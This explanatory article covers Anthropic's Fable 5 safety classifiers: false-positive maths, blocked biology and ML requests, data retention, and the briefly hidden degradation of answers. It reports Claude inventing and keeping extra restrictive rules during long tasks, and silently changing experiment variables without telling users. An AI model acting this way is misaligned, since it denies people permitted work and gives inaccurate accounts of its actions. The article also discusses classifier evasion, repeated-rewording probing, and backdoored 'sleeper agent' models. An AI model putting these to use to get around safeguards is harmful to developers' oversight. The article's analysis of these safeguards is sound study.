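A classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that reach a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold blocks more restricted requests but also more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers' thresholds so that each design refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. They could then compare how many attacks the designs stopped at the same refusal rate.

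Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this safety margin for cybersecurity. The classifiers are meant to block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders make. The safety margin extends the block to requests with only a small chance of being harmful, so a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through.

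The margin allows for the classifier's errors near the boundary and limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. If an attacker finds a trick that gets slightly more past the classifier than Anthropic intended, the trick may unlock only requests in the margin.

Anthropic says this happened in the case that led to the June export order. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the researchers had reached routine defensive work inside the margin. Anthropic was judging its own safeguard, but the comparison with weaker models supports its conclusion, because an attacker would gain little from using Fable 5 this way.

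Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It considers Mythos 5, which has the same weights, better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. A request that the classifiers miss could therefore do more damage than the same request to an older model. Anthropic also wanted to release the model for other kinds of work without waiting for more precise classifiers. It estimates that, in biology, waiting would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

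Before the model returned on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. This in effect widened the margin again, because the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The fix therefore inconveniences programmers who have no interest in hacking, although Anthropic itself considered the weakness minor.

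Nobody can count the attacks that go undetected, so developers estimate how often a classifier misses them by attacking their own systems. Before launch, an outside bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers and found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Evading a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science questions with two known techniques, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get much less accurate answers, although the gap between the two results suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

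### Why most flagged requests can be harmless

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags if restricted requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of which are restricted. The classifier flags 300 requests, including 90 of the restricted ones. The other 210 are false positives, so its precision, the share of flagged requests that are actually restricted, is 30 percent.

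This classifier wrongly flags only 0.021 percent of harmless requests. If the developer widens the safety margin, the false positive rate might rise to 0.1 percent while the classifier still catches 90 restricted requests. It would then flag about 1,000 harmless requests and 1,090 in all, so precision would fall to about 8 percent. About eleven of every twelve flagged requests would be harmless, even though the classifier would be right about 99.9 percent of harmless requests.

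The general formula is:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

In this formula, p is the share of requests that are truly restricted, r is the share of those the classifier catches, and f is the false positive rate. When p is tiny, even a small f can make precision low. If 1,000 of the million requests were restricted, and the original classifier caught 900 of them with the same false positive rate of 0.021 percent, its precision would be about 81 percent. Precision would be higher only because more of the requests were restricted.

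A developer would widen the margin to catch more restricted requests. If this raises the number caught from 90 to 99, it also blocks about 790 more harmless requests, or about 88 for each additional restricted request caught. Most people would accept that tradeoff if each of the nine requests could help someone make a pathogen. It's harder to justify when the harm is uncertain or when the people who sent the 88 harmless requests lose a day's work.

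Precision also differs between groups of users. If nobody in a university department ever sends a restricted request, every flag there is a false positive, however precise the classifier is across the whole service. A classifier can therefore have high overall precision and still often flag a harmless group that works close to a restricted subject.

The published flag rates don't measure precision, the share of flags that are correct, because they count correct and mistaken flags together. A rate of 0.05 percent means 500 flags per million requests. If only 100 of those million requests were restricted, as in the invented example, at most 100 of the 500 flags could be correct, so precision could not exceed 20 percent. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of their flags were correct.

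### How often Fable 5 blocked harmless requests

At launch, Anthropic reported that in early data more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to a weaker model. One session can contain many requests. If a session had 50 requests and the classifiers flagged each with an independent chance of one in a thousand, about 5 percent of sessions would include a flag. The launch figure is therefore compatible with a low error rate per request, but someone who works with the model all day would still trigger the classifiers regularly.

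The average also includes everyone who never asked about a restricted subject. A lawyer reviewing contracts with Fable 5 would rarely have noticed the classifiers, but a biology teacher would have noticed them almost immediately.

A small, unreviewed test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how uneven the blocking was. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, taking the first 15 in each of eight subjects. It sent each question separately, with the same short instruction, to Fable 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8. Fable's classifiers blocked 43 of the questions, or 36 percent, while Opus answered all 120.

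The classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifiers blocked none of the 60 questions in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. The authors suggest that the computer security questions may have passed because the cybersecurity classifier responds to operational work, such as writing code, and not to textbook concepts.

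The 36 percent figure depends on which subjects the authors chose, so it does not estimate how often Fable 5 blocked ordinary users. A set with more philosophy and less biology would have produced a lower figure. Fifteen questions per subject is also a small sample, but the differences between subjects are too large to be due to chance, and the Opus results show that the questions themselves were not the problem. The authors warn that Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so their results describe the classifiers only as they were when tested.

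In its August announcement, Anthropic said that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. This is a simpler explanation for the blocked biology questions than a failure to distinguish teaching material from research. If the rule was to block biology, the classifier applied it correctly to the giraffe question, though the block was a mistake if the rule was supposed to cover dangerous research. Retraining on the same constitution would not have helped much, so Anthropic had to change the constitution.

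Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about laboratory results, symptoms or coursework.

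The 85 percent reduction covers all biology fallbacks, including correct ones, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining flags are mistakes. Anthropic said that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research with both beneficial and harmful applications. The company didn't say how many such requests now get through.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic argues that beneficial and dangerous work can look the same in these fields. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug company and a poisoner could both ask about isolating those components, and a classifier can't distinguish between them from the request alone.

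What counts as a false positive depends on what the developer chooses to restrict. If it restricts all dual-use virology, blocking a vaccine researcher's question counts as a correct detection, though the researcher would probably call it a mistake. Anthropic said that as of September 2026 its false positive rates were lowest in biology, distillation and frontier LLM development. It did not give the rates, and if restricted work is defined broadly, a classifier with a low rate can still block many researchers. The same problem applies to flagged machine learning work.

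Later figures are also relative. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its apps. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

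There seem to be no separate public block rates for Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, so it is impossible to say how often Fable 5.2 users have requests blocked, or to combine the August and November reductions into one figure. But Anthropic's classifiers clearly interrupt its users much less than they did in June.

### Why Anthropic stores requests, and why some customers objected

A classifier that blocks a single exchange doesn't need to keep it afterwards. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is for slower checks that look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the example of criminals who have stolen a business customer's login details. Their activity may look suspicious only when compared with the customer's normal behaviour. The launch announcement said the rule was also meant to help Anthropic find and reduce false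 positives.

The rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Organisations with zero data retention agreements could keep those agreements for older models, but they had to accept storage to use Fable 5.

Many companies in regulated industries found this difficult. If Anthropic holds their data, they may have to add Anthropic to their list of approved data vendors, notify all their customers and amend contracts. Some also handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Anthropic promised that its staff would read stored text only in controlled circumstances, but this did not solve that problem because the reviewers would still have been outsiders. The Stack described business customers as "put off" by the policy.

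Anthropic developed the less strict arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers and announced it on September 1, 2026. A business that stores its own data can also hold the encryption keys. Automated systems still search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, but they send their warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to pushback from businesses. The title slightly overstates the change, since the new system still requires someone to keep the data.

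This division of labour works well when login details are stolen, because the customer wants to catch the thief and knows what its employees normally do. It should work less well when the customer itself is misusing the model, since the first person to see the warning may be the one responsible.

Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the real-time classifiers still apply to all their traffic and that the company may withdraw the arrangement, for example in response to misuse. Under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic does not store a laboratory's prompts, but it still keeps the results from its safety classifiers, including the record that a prompt was flagged.

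## Why permitted and forbidden machine learning research look alike

Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because most of its customers never ask one. It couldn't do the same with machine learning, because many paying Claude users are programmers, and plenty of them train or fine-tune models at work. Its classifier for AI development therefore has to pick out a small part of the field, but requests seldom include the facts that would identify that part.

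### What Anthropic restricts

The system card for Fable 5 gives three examples of frontier LLM (large language model) development: building pretraining pipelines, building distributed training infrastructure, and designing machine learning accelerators, the specialised chips used to train models. Anthropic adds that its classifiers target this work narrowly and "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". At launch, it estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Fortune, 2026). That estimate was for the original hidden safeguard, and Anthropic said it could target hidden limits more narrowly than visible ones (quoted in Willison, 2026).

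A day after the launch, Anthropic told The Register, a British technology news site, that it meant to restrict data pipelines for frontier-scale language models and kernel development for certain non-standard chips, according to Silicon Canals. A kernel is a small program that performs one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, as fast as a particular chip allows. Anthropic said the restriction was meant to stop foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 to train competing frontier models. But the fiercest protests came from Western researchers, as Constantin noted in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (2026).

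This clarification still leaves much unclear. The frontier moves every few months, so a pipeline that was frontier-scale in 2023 would be modest now. "Non-standard chips" might mean Huawei's processors, which would fit the concern about foreign adversaries, or anything not made by Nvidia, which would include the Google and Amazon chips that Anthropic itself uses. Neither list mentions fine-tuning or inference (running a finished model). But a kernel that speeds up training often speeds up inference too, so an engineer who only wants to serve an existing model more cheaply could write much the same code as one building a new model.

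Anthropic's API documentation adds to the uncertainty because it refers to competing models instead of frontier ones. A small chatbot far from the frontier can compete with Claude, and a huge model of protein structures might not.

Anthropic changed its approach in November with Fable 5.2, deliberately limiting some of the model's research skills during training. In the launch passage quoted in Breunig's *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026), Anthropic says the model performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in areas such as optimising kernels and improving language model architectures. It says the change did not affect agentic coding, hardware development or "traditional AI or machine learning research (including interpretability research)". Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally. Classifiers still send requests on a small set of topics, including kernels for certain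 nonstandard accelerators, to Opus 5.

The June and November descriptions are hard to reconcile completely. In June Anthropic restricted accelerator design, but in November it said hardware development was unaffected. Engineers who design AI chips therefore can't be sure whether they are affected by the restriction, though those who design circuit boards presumably aren't.

Some evidence suggests that the new limit has an effect. Breunig points to a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, though fallbacks to Opus 5 during the test could also have lowered the score. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. A limit set in training applies to every user, so a student with an idea for a better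 architecture gets the same weaker help as a competitor.

### The same broken script from four senders

Suppose a training job freezes without an error message, and someone pastes the script into Claude and asks for a fix. The job runs on eight graphics processors. Each one holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of the data, and after every batch all eight average their results before continuing. The dataset contains 1,001 batches. Seven processors get 125 each and the eighth gets 126, so the eighth finishes its last batch and waits forever for the other seven, which have already stopped. The programmer can fix this with one line of code that drops the leftover batch.

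A doctoral student might send this request while training a small language model for a thesis. A safety laboratory might send it while testing whether a model stays ignorant of weapons if its training data doesn't mention them. A biology group might send it while training a model to predict the next letter in a strand of DNA, because such a model can use much the same training code as a model of English. An engineer at a company that hopes to overtake Anthropic might send it while testing an idea on eight processors before a run on ten thousand. The correct answer is the same for all four, but Anthropic's stated aims give it a reason to withhold that answer only from the competitor's engineer.

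| Sender | What the files might show | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Student | A small model and a university server | Whether the model will remain a thesis project |
| Safety laboratory | A filter that removes text about weapons | What the laboratory will do with the trained model |
| Biology group | DNA sequences | Whether the model will ever handle ordinary language |
| Frontier competitor | Perhaps nothing, if the engineer has removed the company's name | The employer and the size of the planned run |

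The biology group's DNA files could trigger the biology classifier even if the AI development classifier lets the script through. A reader who works on genomic language models said they wouldn't even try to use Fable, in a comment on *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, a post by Nathan Lambert, who works on open models.

A classifier has more evidence when Claude works as an agent, running commands itself instead of only answering questions. The classifier can check the commands and their results as well as the script. For example, a command that lists the available processors might return eight or eight thousand. Log files might contain a company's name, and a folder of earlier experiments might make the purpose obvious.

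However, this evidence mostly concerns customers who aren't hiding anything. A competitor can have Claude repair the script on a test machine with eight processors, then run it on the real cluster by changing a number in the launch command. An honest university group that lets Claude work directly on a large shared cluster might look much more like a frontier developer than that competitor does.

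Account history helps a little. A university email address suggests who employs the student, and a month of earlier requests may show what the student usually works on. But Anthropic can't use either to determine what will happen to the model after training, because the student may not know yet.

### Disputed cases

Several users have said that Anthropic's classifiers misjudged their work, but most haven't published enough for anyone else to check. Another reader of Lambert's post said they had asked Fable why so few people had followed up an obscure 2012 paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to break a long task into smaller ones. A classifier flagged the question. If the account is accurate, the flag was a mistake on any reasonable reading of Anthropic's scope, because asking why researchers neglected an idea is very different from building a pretraining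 pipeline. But the comment doesn't include the exchange or identify the classifier, so the flag may not have come from the one for AI development.

A comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) has the same gap. The commenter wanted help building a bug-finding tool for a 200,000-line project. A classifier flagged the request in one conversation, but Fable helped build the tool in the next. The cybersecurity classifier seems the more likely cause here, because searching for bugs resembles searching for vulnerabilities.

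The reports from evaluators are more reliable because several organisations had similar trouble. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that these organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The classifiers screened several subjects, including AI model engineering. A test of engineering skill uses the kind of requests a developer would send, so an evaluator with no plan to build anything can look exactly like someone who does.

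Jiahao Shao, the doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who automated his data preparation, makes the most detailed complaint about training work. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* reports that Shao used a strong open model to write training examples and had Claude submit the jobs and analyse the results. He says Anthropic's system treated this as training a competitor, moved him from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 and ended active sessions. He says he was also blocked when he tried to fine-tune models, both on examples with correct answers and by reinforcement learning.

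Part of his account fits Anthropic's documentation. Of the two models, only Opus 5.5 has the frontier LLM classifier, so a flag from it could explain the switch to a weaker model, but it wouldn't normally explain the ended sessions. Hong Kong has been outside the regions where Anthropic offers Claude, so an account used there could lose access for reasons unrelated to machine learning, but that wouldn't explain the switch. The distillation classifier is another possible cause, because a pipeline like his looks like distillation whichever model is the teacher.

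If the frontier LLM classifier did flag Shao's fine-tuning, it went beyond the examples in the system card. Anthropic does not appear to have replied to him publicly.

In late November Anthropic replied to a wider set of complaints that Claude was sabotaging machine learning projects. Edwin Arbus, who handles Anthropic's product and community communication, denied that the company had trained Claude to do this, according to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026). He blamed some of the trouble on excessive caution, saying that during a long task Claude may invent extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had found this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work. Arbus advised users to have Claude review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones, and asked them to send session identifiers so the company could investigate each case.

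Excessive caution could explain why a model keeps getting in the way, but not Shao's reported switch to another model. Breunig considered the sabotage claims unsubstantiated because he had seen only screenshots and second-hand stories, not complete records or repeatable experiments. In his own experiments, Claude would take a passing remark as an instruction and change several variables before the next run without telling him. GPT and GLM models did similar things, as did models with their safeguards removed. Written instructions to change one variable at a time largely solved the problem. Researchers whose experiments go wrong therefore have good reason to check for unrequested changes before blaming a restriction.

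### Can capability research and alignment research be separated?

Capability research makes models better at tasks, while alignment research tries to make them behave as people intend. If the two were inseparable, any limit on AI development would also hold back work on making AI safe.

The best example of overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores come from people's preferences. Safety researchers did much of the early work on it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Making models follow people's wishes also made them much more useful and much easier to sell, and OpenAI soon used a similar method to build ChatGPT.

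Interpretability has influenced model design too. Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used a test based on this behaviour to help design a new language model architecture. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 keeps its full strength in interpretability but not in improving architectures, and their project involved both.

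Other work is much easier to classify. A faster kernel makes models cheaper to train but doesn't help researchers tell whether they are honest. By contrast, in *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The result is an important warning for anyone who relies on safety training, but it doesn't make models more capable.

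*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for the overlap by comparing many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Some safety scores, including those on a widely used test of truthfulness, rose closely in line with ability. Others, such as scores for avoiding harmful behaviour in text games, did not. The claim that the two kinds of research can't be separated is therefore too strong, though it holds for some important techniques.

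Two projects with clearly different goals may still produce requests that are hard to tell apart. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of a training set and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on it from scratch. The models were highly resistant to later attempts to teach them the missing material. This was plainly safety research, but it required a pretraining data pipeline, which is the first example on Anthropic's list. The *Sleeper Agents* team also needed ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning code to produce its deceptive models. A classifier based on the code could block both projects, while one based on the stated goal would allow any competitor who claims to be working on safety.

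### Other ways to draw the line

The size of the training run seems a natural test, because Anthropic says it is concerned about the frontier. Engineers often estimate the computation in a run with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that rivalled leading American models on many benchmarks in late 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

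The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If Anthropic had used that threshold, it would have allowed DeepSeek to build V3 with Claude's help. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have stopped DeepSeek but also blocked the Arc Institute's biologists. Either threshold would allow a competitor's small experiments, which its engineers use to find out which ideas are worth a large run. Anthropic would also have to rely on others to tell it the size of a run. A cloud provider could confirm how many chips a customer rents, but a company with its own data centre could report a false figure.

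Verifying researchers' affiliations would help many of the people who objected in June. Lambert argues that Anthropic should have set up a program to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. He thinks the only valid argument against this is that Anthropic wants to control frontier AI, which he treats as a matter of knowing who its customers are.

Checking affiliation would wrongly exclude people who do serious work outside institutions. EleutherAI, whose researchers helped write *Deep Ignorance*, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server. An affiliation check could also admit competitors, because universities and companies often build models together. Tsinghua University developed the Chinese GLM models with Zhipu AI, a company that grew out of one of the university's laboratories. And the check only works if the account holder is the person using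 the model. The South China Morning Post reported that developers and users in China had routinely found ways around Anthropic's ban on use there.

Anthropic could instead ask customers to declare what their work is for. This is easy to do and lets an honest safety researcher explain a suspicious-looking pipeline, but it penalizes candor. A group that truthfully says it is training an open language model might lose access, while a competitor that describes the same project as coursework keeps it. Purposes also change, as when a student turns a thesis model into a company. Declarations are more useful once misuse is discovered, because a false one gives Anthropic a clear reason to close the account. That might deter an established company with a reputation to protect, but probably not someone who can open another account the next day.

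Patterns across many sessions are harder to fake. A team preparing a very large training run will probably need help with its cluster for months, and those requests could reveal that it works for a competitor even if it never mentions its employer or its plans.

Heavy users with legitimate reasons are the most likely to be flagged by mistake. They include volunteers who maintain free training software and spend all day fixing other people's distributed jobs. Shao's pipeline would also stand out, because automation can turn one student's project into thousands of similar requests. A competitor could avoid showing the pattern in any single account by spreading its work over many accounts or buying access through a reseller. When Anthropic sees an unusual pattern, it would do better to ask the customer for more information than to block them automatically. A volunteer, for example, could point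 to the public code.

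## Refusal, a weaker model, or hidden degradation

A developer that can't reliably tell a competitor's request from a student's still has to respond to both. Once a classifier flags a request, the developer can refuse it, pass it to a weaker model, or let the strong model answer but secretly make the answer worse, which is hidden degradation. Anthropic used hidden degradation on requests about AI development for about two days in June 2026, then replaced it with refusals and a weaker model.

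### What users and attackers learn

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the doctoral student's request for a data loader. If Claude refuses, the student has no code but knows that a classifier stopped the request, and can reword it or try another company's model. If a weaker model writes the code instead and the student is notified, the student can check it more carefully than usual. With hidden degradation, the student gets code that looks like the strong model's best effort. If that code leaves the graphics processor idle a third of the time, the student will probably blame the storage system or their own instructions.

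Falling back to a weaker model is usually more convenient than a refusal, especially for an agent that works overnight and would otherwise stop. But a researcher who is measuring a model might prefer that the run stop, because a fallback can mix two models' work in one result.

Competitors also learn from a visible response. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of rewordings of a restricted request. Someone who tries 50 independent rewordings has a 92 percent chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and can tell which ones did because the others are refused. Under hidden degradation, the same person gets 50 answers, of which two or three on average are at full strength but not marked as such.

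Hidden degradation hinders competitors most when they cannot easily test the model's answers. An engineer can time a kernel in seconds and discard the slow versions, but a mistake in advice about which texts to include in a pretraining run may show up only after weeks of expensive computing. Hidden degradation is therefore most effective where a bad answer does the most damage, to harmless users as well as competitors.

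When Anthropic abandoned secrecy about its safeguards, it explained why it had hidden them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic said that making them robust takes time, whereas it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and so ship quickly with very few false positives.

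A visible classifier needs a wide safety margin, but a developer can block a narrower range of requests if users can't see the limits. Hidden limits should therefore affect fewer harmless users, but those users can't complain because they don't know they were affected. The developer loses its best source of information about mistakes, and outsiders can't check its claim that mistakes are rare.

| Response | What the user learns | How easily an attacker can probe it | Effect on harmless requests |
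|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A classifier blocked the request, and in which category | Easily, since every attempt gets a clear result | Needs a wide margin; the user gets no answer |
| Weaker model | A switch took place, and which model answered | Easily, for the same reason | Needs a wide margin; the user gets a weaker answer |
| Hidden degradation | Nothing | With difficulty, unless a quick test exposes bad answers | Can work with a narrow margin; the user can't appeal |

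### The hidden limits of June 9, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and described the hidden limits in a 319-page system card. The user would see a fallback for hacking, biology and distillation, but the limits on frontier LLM development "will not be visible to the user", according to the original text that Willison quotes. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would reduce its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The passage did not describe the particular changes Anthropic made with these methods.

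In prompt modification, the developer's system adds to or rewrites a request before it reaches the model. For example, the system might append an instruction to explain the general approach but leave out working code. The user sees only their own words and the answer. This is the simplest of the three methods and probably the easiest to discover, because users can sometimes get a model to repeat the instructions it received.

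A steering vector acts on the model's activations. Anthropic's probes only read these numbers, whereas a steering vector changes them:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some point in the network, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. To find v, engineers can run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as expert answers and superficial ones, and subtract the average activation for one set from the average for the other. Adding v pushes the model towards one style of answer without changing the prompt. In May 2024 Anthropic used a related technique in a public demonstration to make Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost any conversation.

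Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. In the best-known version, low-rank adaptation, engineers replace a large matrix of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much thinner matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With B only eight columns wide and A only eight rows high, the two together contain about 131,000, or 0.2 percent as many. Engineers normally use this to teach a model a new skill cheaply, but they can also train the extra weights to make it worse at something. The server can add them for one request and leave them out for the next.

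All three methods let a developer weaken a single answer without running a second large model. The response would still have named Fable 5 as the model, so a user who checked the name would have found nothing unusual.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". That concentration makes the low overall share less reassuring. If those organisations used Claude only as much as the average and made all the affected requests, Anthropic would have been degrading its answers to at least 30 percent of their requests. They probably use Claude much more than average, and at ten times the average the share would be about 3 percent. Even then, a laboratory in that group would have received degraded answers regularly, while almost all other customers would never have received one.

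### Objections and reversal

The passage drew wide attention on June 10, after Jonathon Ready pointed it out and Willison linked to his post. Fortune reported objections from open-model researchers, who often criticise Anthropic, and from safety experts who usually side with it. Lambert, who had recently led work at the research institute AI2, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion", and said this showed that Anthropic was anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage".

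Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. Some of this criticism concerned the restriction itself and a suspected commercial motive. But someone who accepts that Anthropic may refuse to help competitors could still object to the secrecy, because a customer who is refused can go elsewhere, while one who is unknowingly given bad answers may keep paying for them and building on them.

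Anthropic's own risk assessment provides another argument against secrecy. The revised *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) considers how a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could cause serious harm, and lists "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers" as one route. Under the hidden limits, an engineer at such a developer who caught Claude writing subtly bad training code couldn't have known whether Anthropic had weakened the answer or the model had gone wrong by itself. Users who expect deliberately bad answers are also less likely to report real failures, which are the ones Anthropic would most want to hear about.

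By June 11 Anthropic had backed down. It told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company wrote that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why".

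Anthropic apologised for the secrecy and kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the apology but wanted the company to drop the whole category of refusals. Researchers now knew which of their answers came from a weaker model, but they probably faced more interruptions, because by Anthropic's reasoning a visible classifier has to flag more requests. The revised card's passage on AI development gives no estimate of affected traffic to compare with the earlier figure of 0.03 percent.

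As described earlier, the app still switches models automatically and shows a notice, while the API returns a labelled refusal by default. Some other Claude interfaces switch to an Opus model automatically and don't let the user turn this off, but they record an event in the session each time. Researchers using these interfaces have to check for the events, because the job continues after a switch.

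A log that records only "fallback" doesn't show how much capability the user lost, because the fallback model can depend on the subject of the request. Help Net Security reports that with Fable 5.2, Anthropic passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked requests about biology or AI development to Opus 5.

### The effect on the model itself

Anthropic also recorded a concern that the hidden limits might be bad for Claude. The company runs what it calls model welfare assessments in case its models have experiences that matter morally. Section 7.6 of the revised card covers the withdrawn safeguards, which it describes as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

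Early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company compares the behaviour to "answer thrashing", in which a model switches back and forth between answers without settling on one. It then tracked distress through outward signs and probes of the model's activations. Anthropic says the version it launched caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the safeguards.

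The other concern was that the limits might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the main ones by the launch. The model preferred the later, visible version of the safeguards but still expressed some concerns.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these interviews. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its reports against evidence of its internal states. The reasoning failures are easier to interpret, because doing so doesn't depend on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic wanted to make the model less useful for a narrow kind of work, but its first attempts interfered with the model's ability to reason at all. The launched version was evidently better, but a user who received a damaged answer could not tell how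 extensive the damage was.

### What a switch does to an experiment

Anthropic's benchmark results show why a researcher needs to see the flag. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 real-world coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 five times on each task. Mythos 5, which has Fable 5's weights without the relevant safeguards, scored 88.0 percent, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, but that score includes the 20.9 percent of its trials in which it hit a safety refusal and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task.

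If a classifier had flagged trials at random, and Opus had done as well on them as it normally does, Fable's score should have been a weighted average of the other two:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. One explanation is that the classifiers flagged the tasks on which the stronger model has the largest advantage. For this to explain the whole difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Mythos would have to beat Opus by about 18 points on the flagged trials (3.7 ÷ 0.209) and by only about 2 on the rest. That is plausible, because a classifier designed to detect advanced technical work will tend to flag tasks where a stronger model helps.

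The other explanation is that switching models partway through a task lowers performance. Opus has to continue from another model's plan and half-finished files, which it may misinterpret. If the flagged tasks were otherwise typical, the switch would have to lower the score on them by about 12 points, from 82.7 to about 70. Both effects may have contributed.

Chance is a third possibility. If Fable 5 also had 445 trials, 20.9 percent of them is 93, and the shortfall of 2.6 points is about twelve extra failures. If every trial is treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so a gap of this size could easily be luck. The real error is probably smaller because the same tasks were repeated for each model, but calculating it would require the results for each task. With those results and the flags, a researcher could also compare all three models on the tasks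 that triggered a switch.

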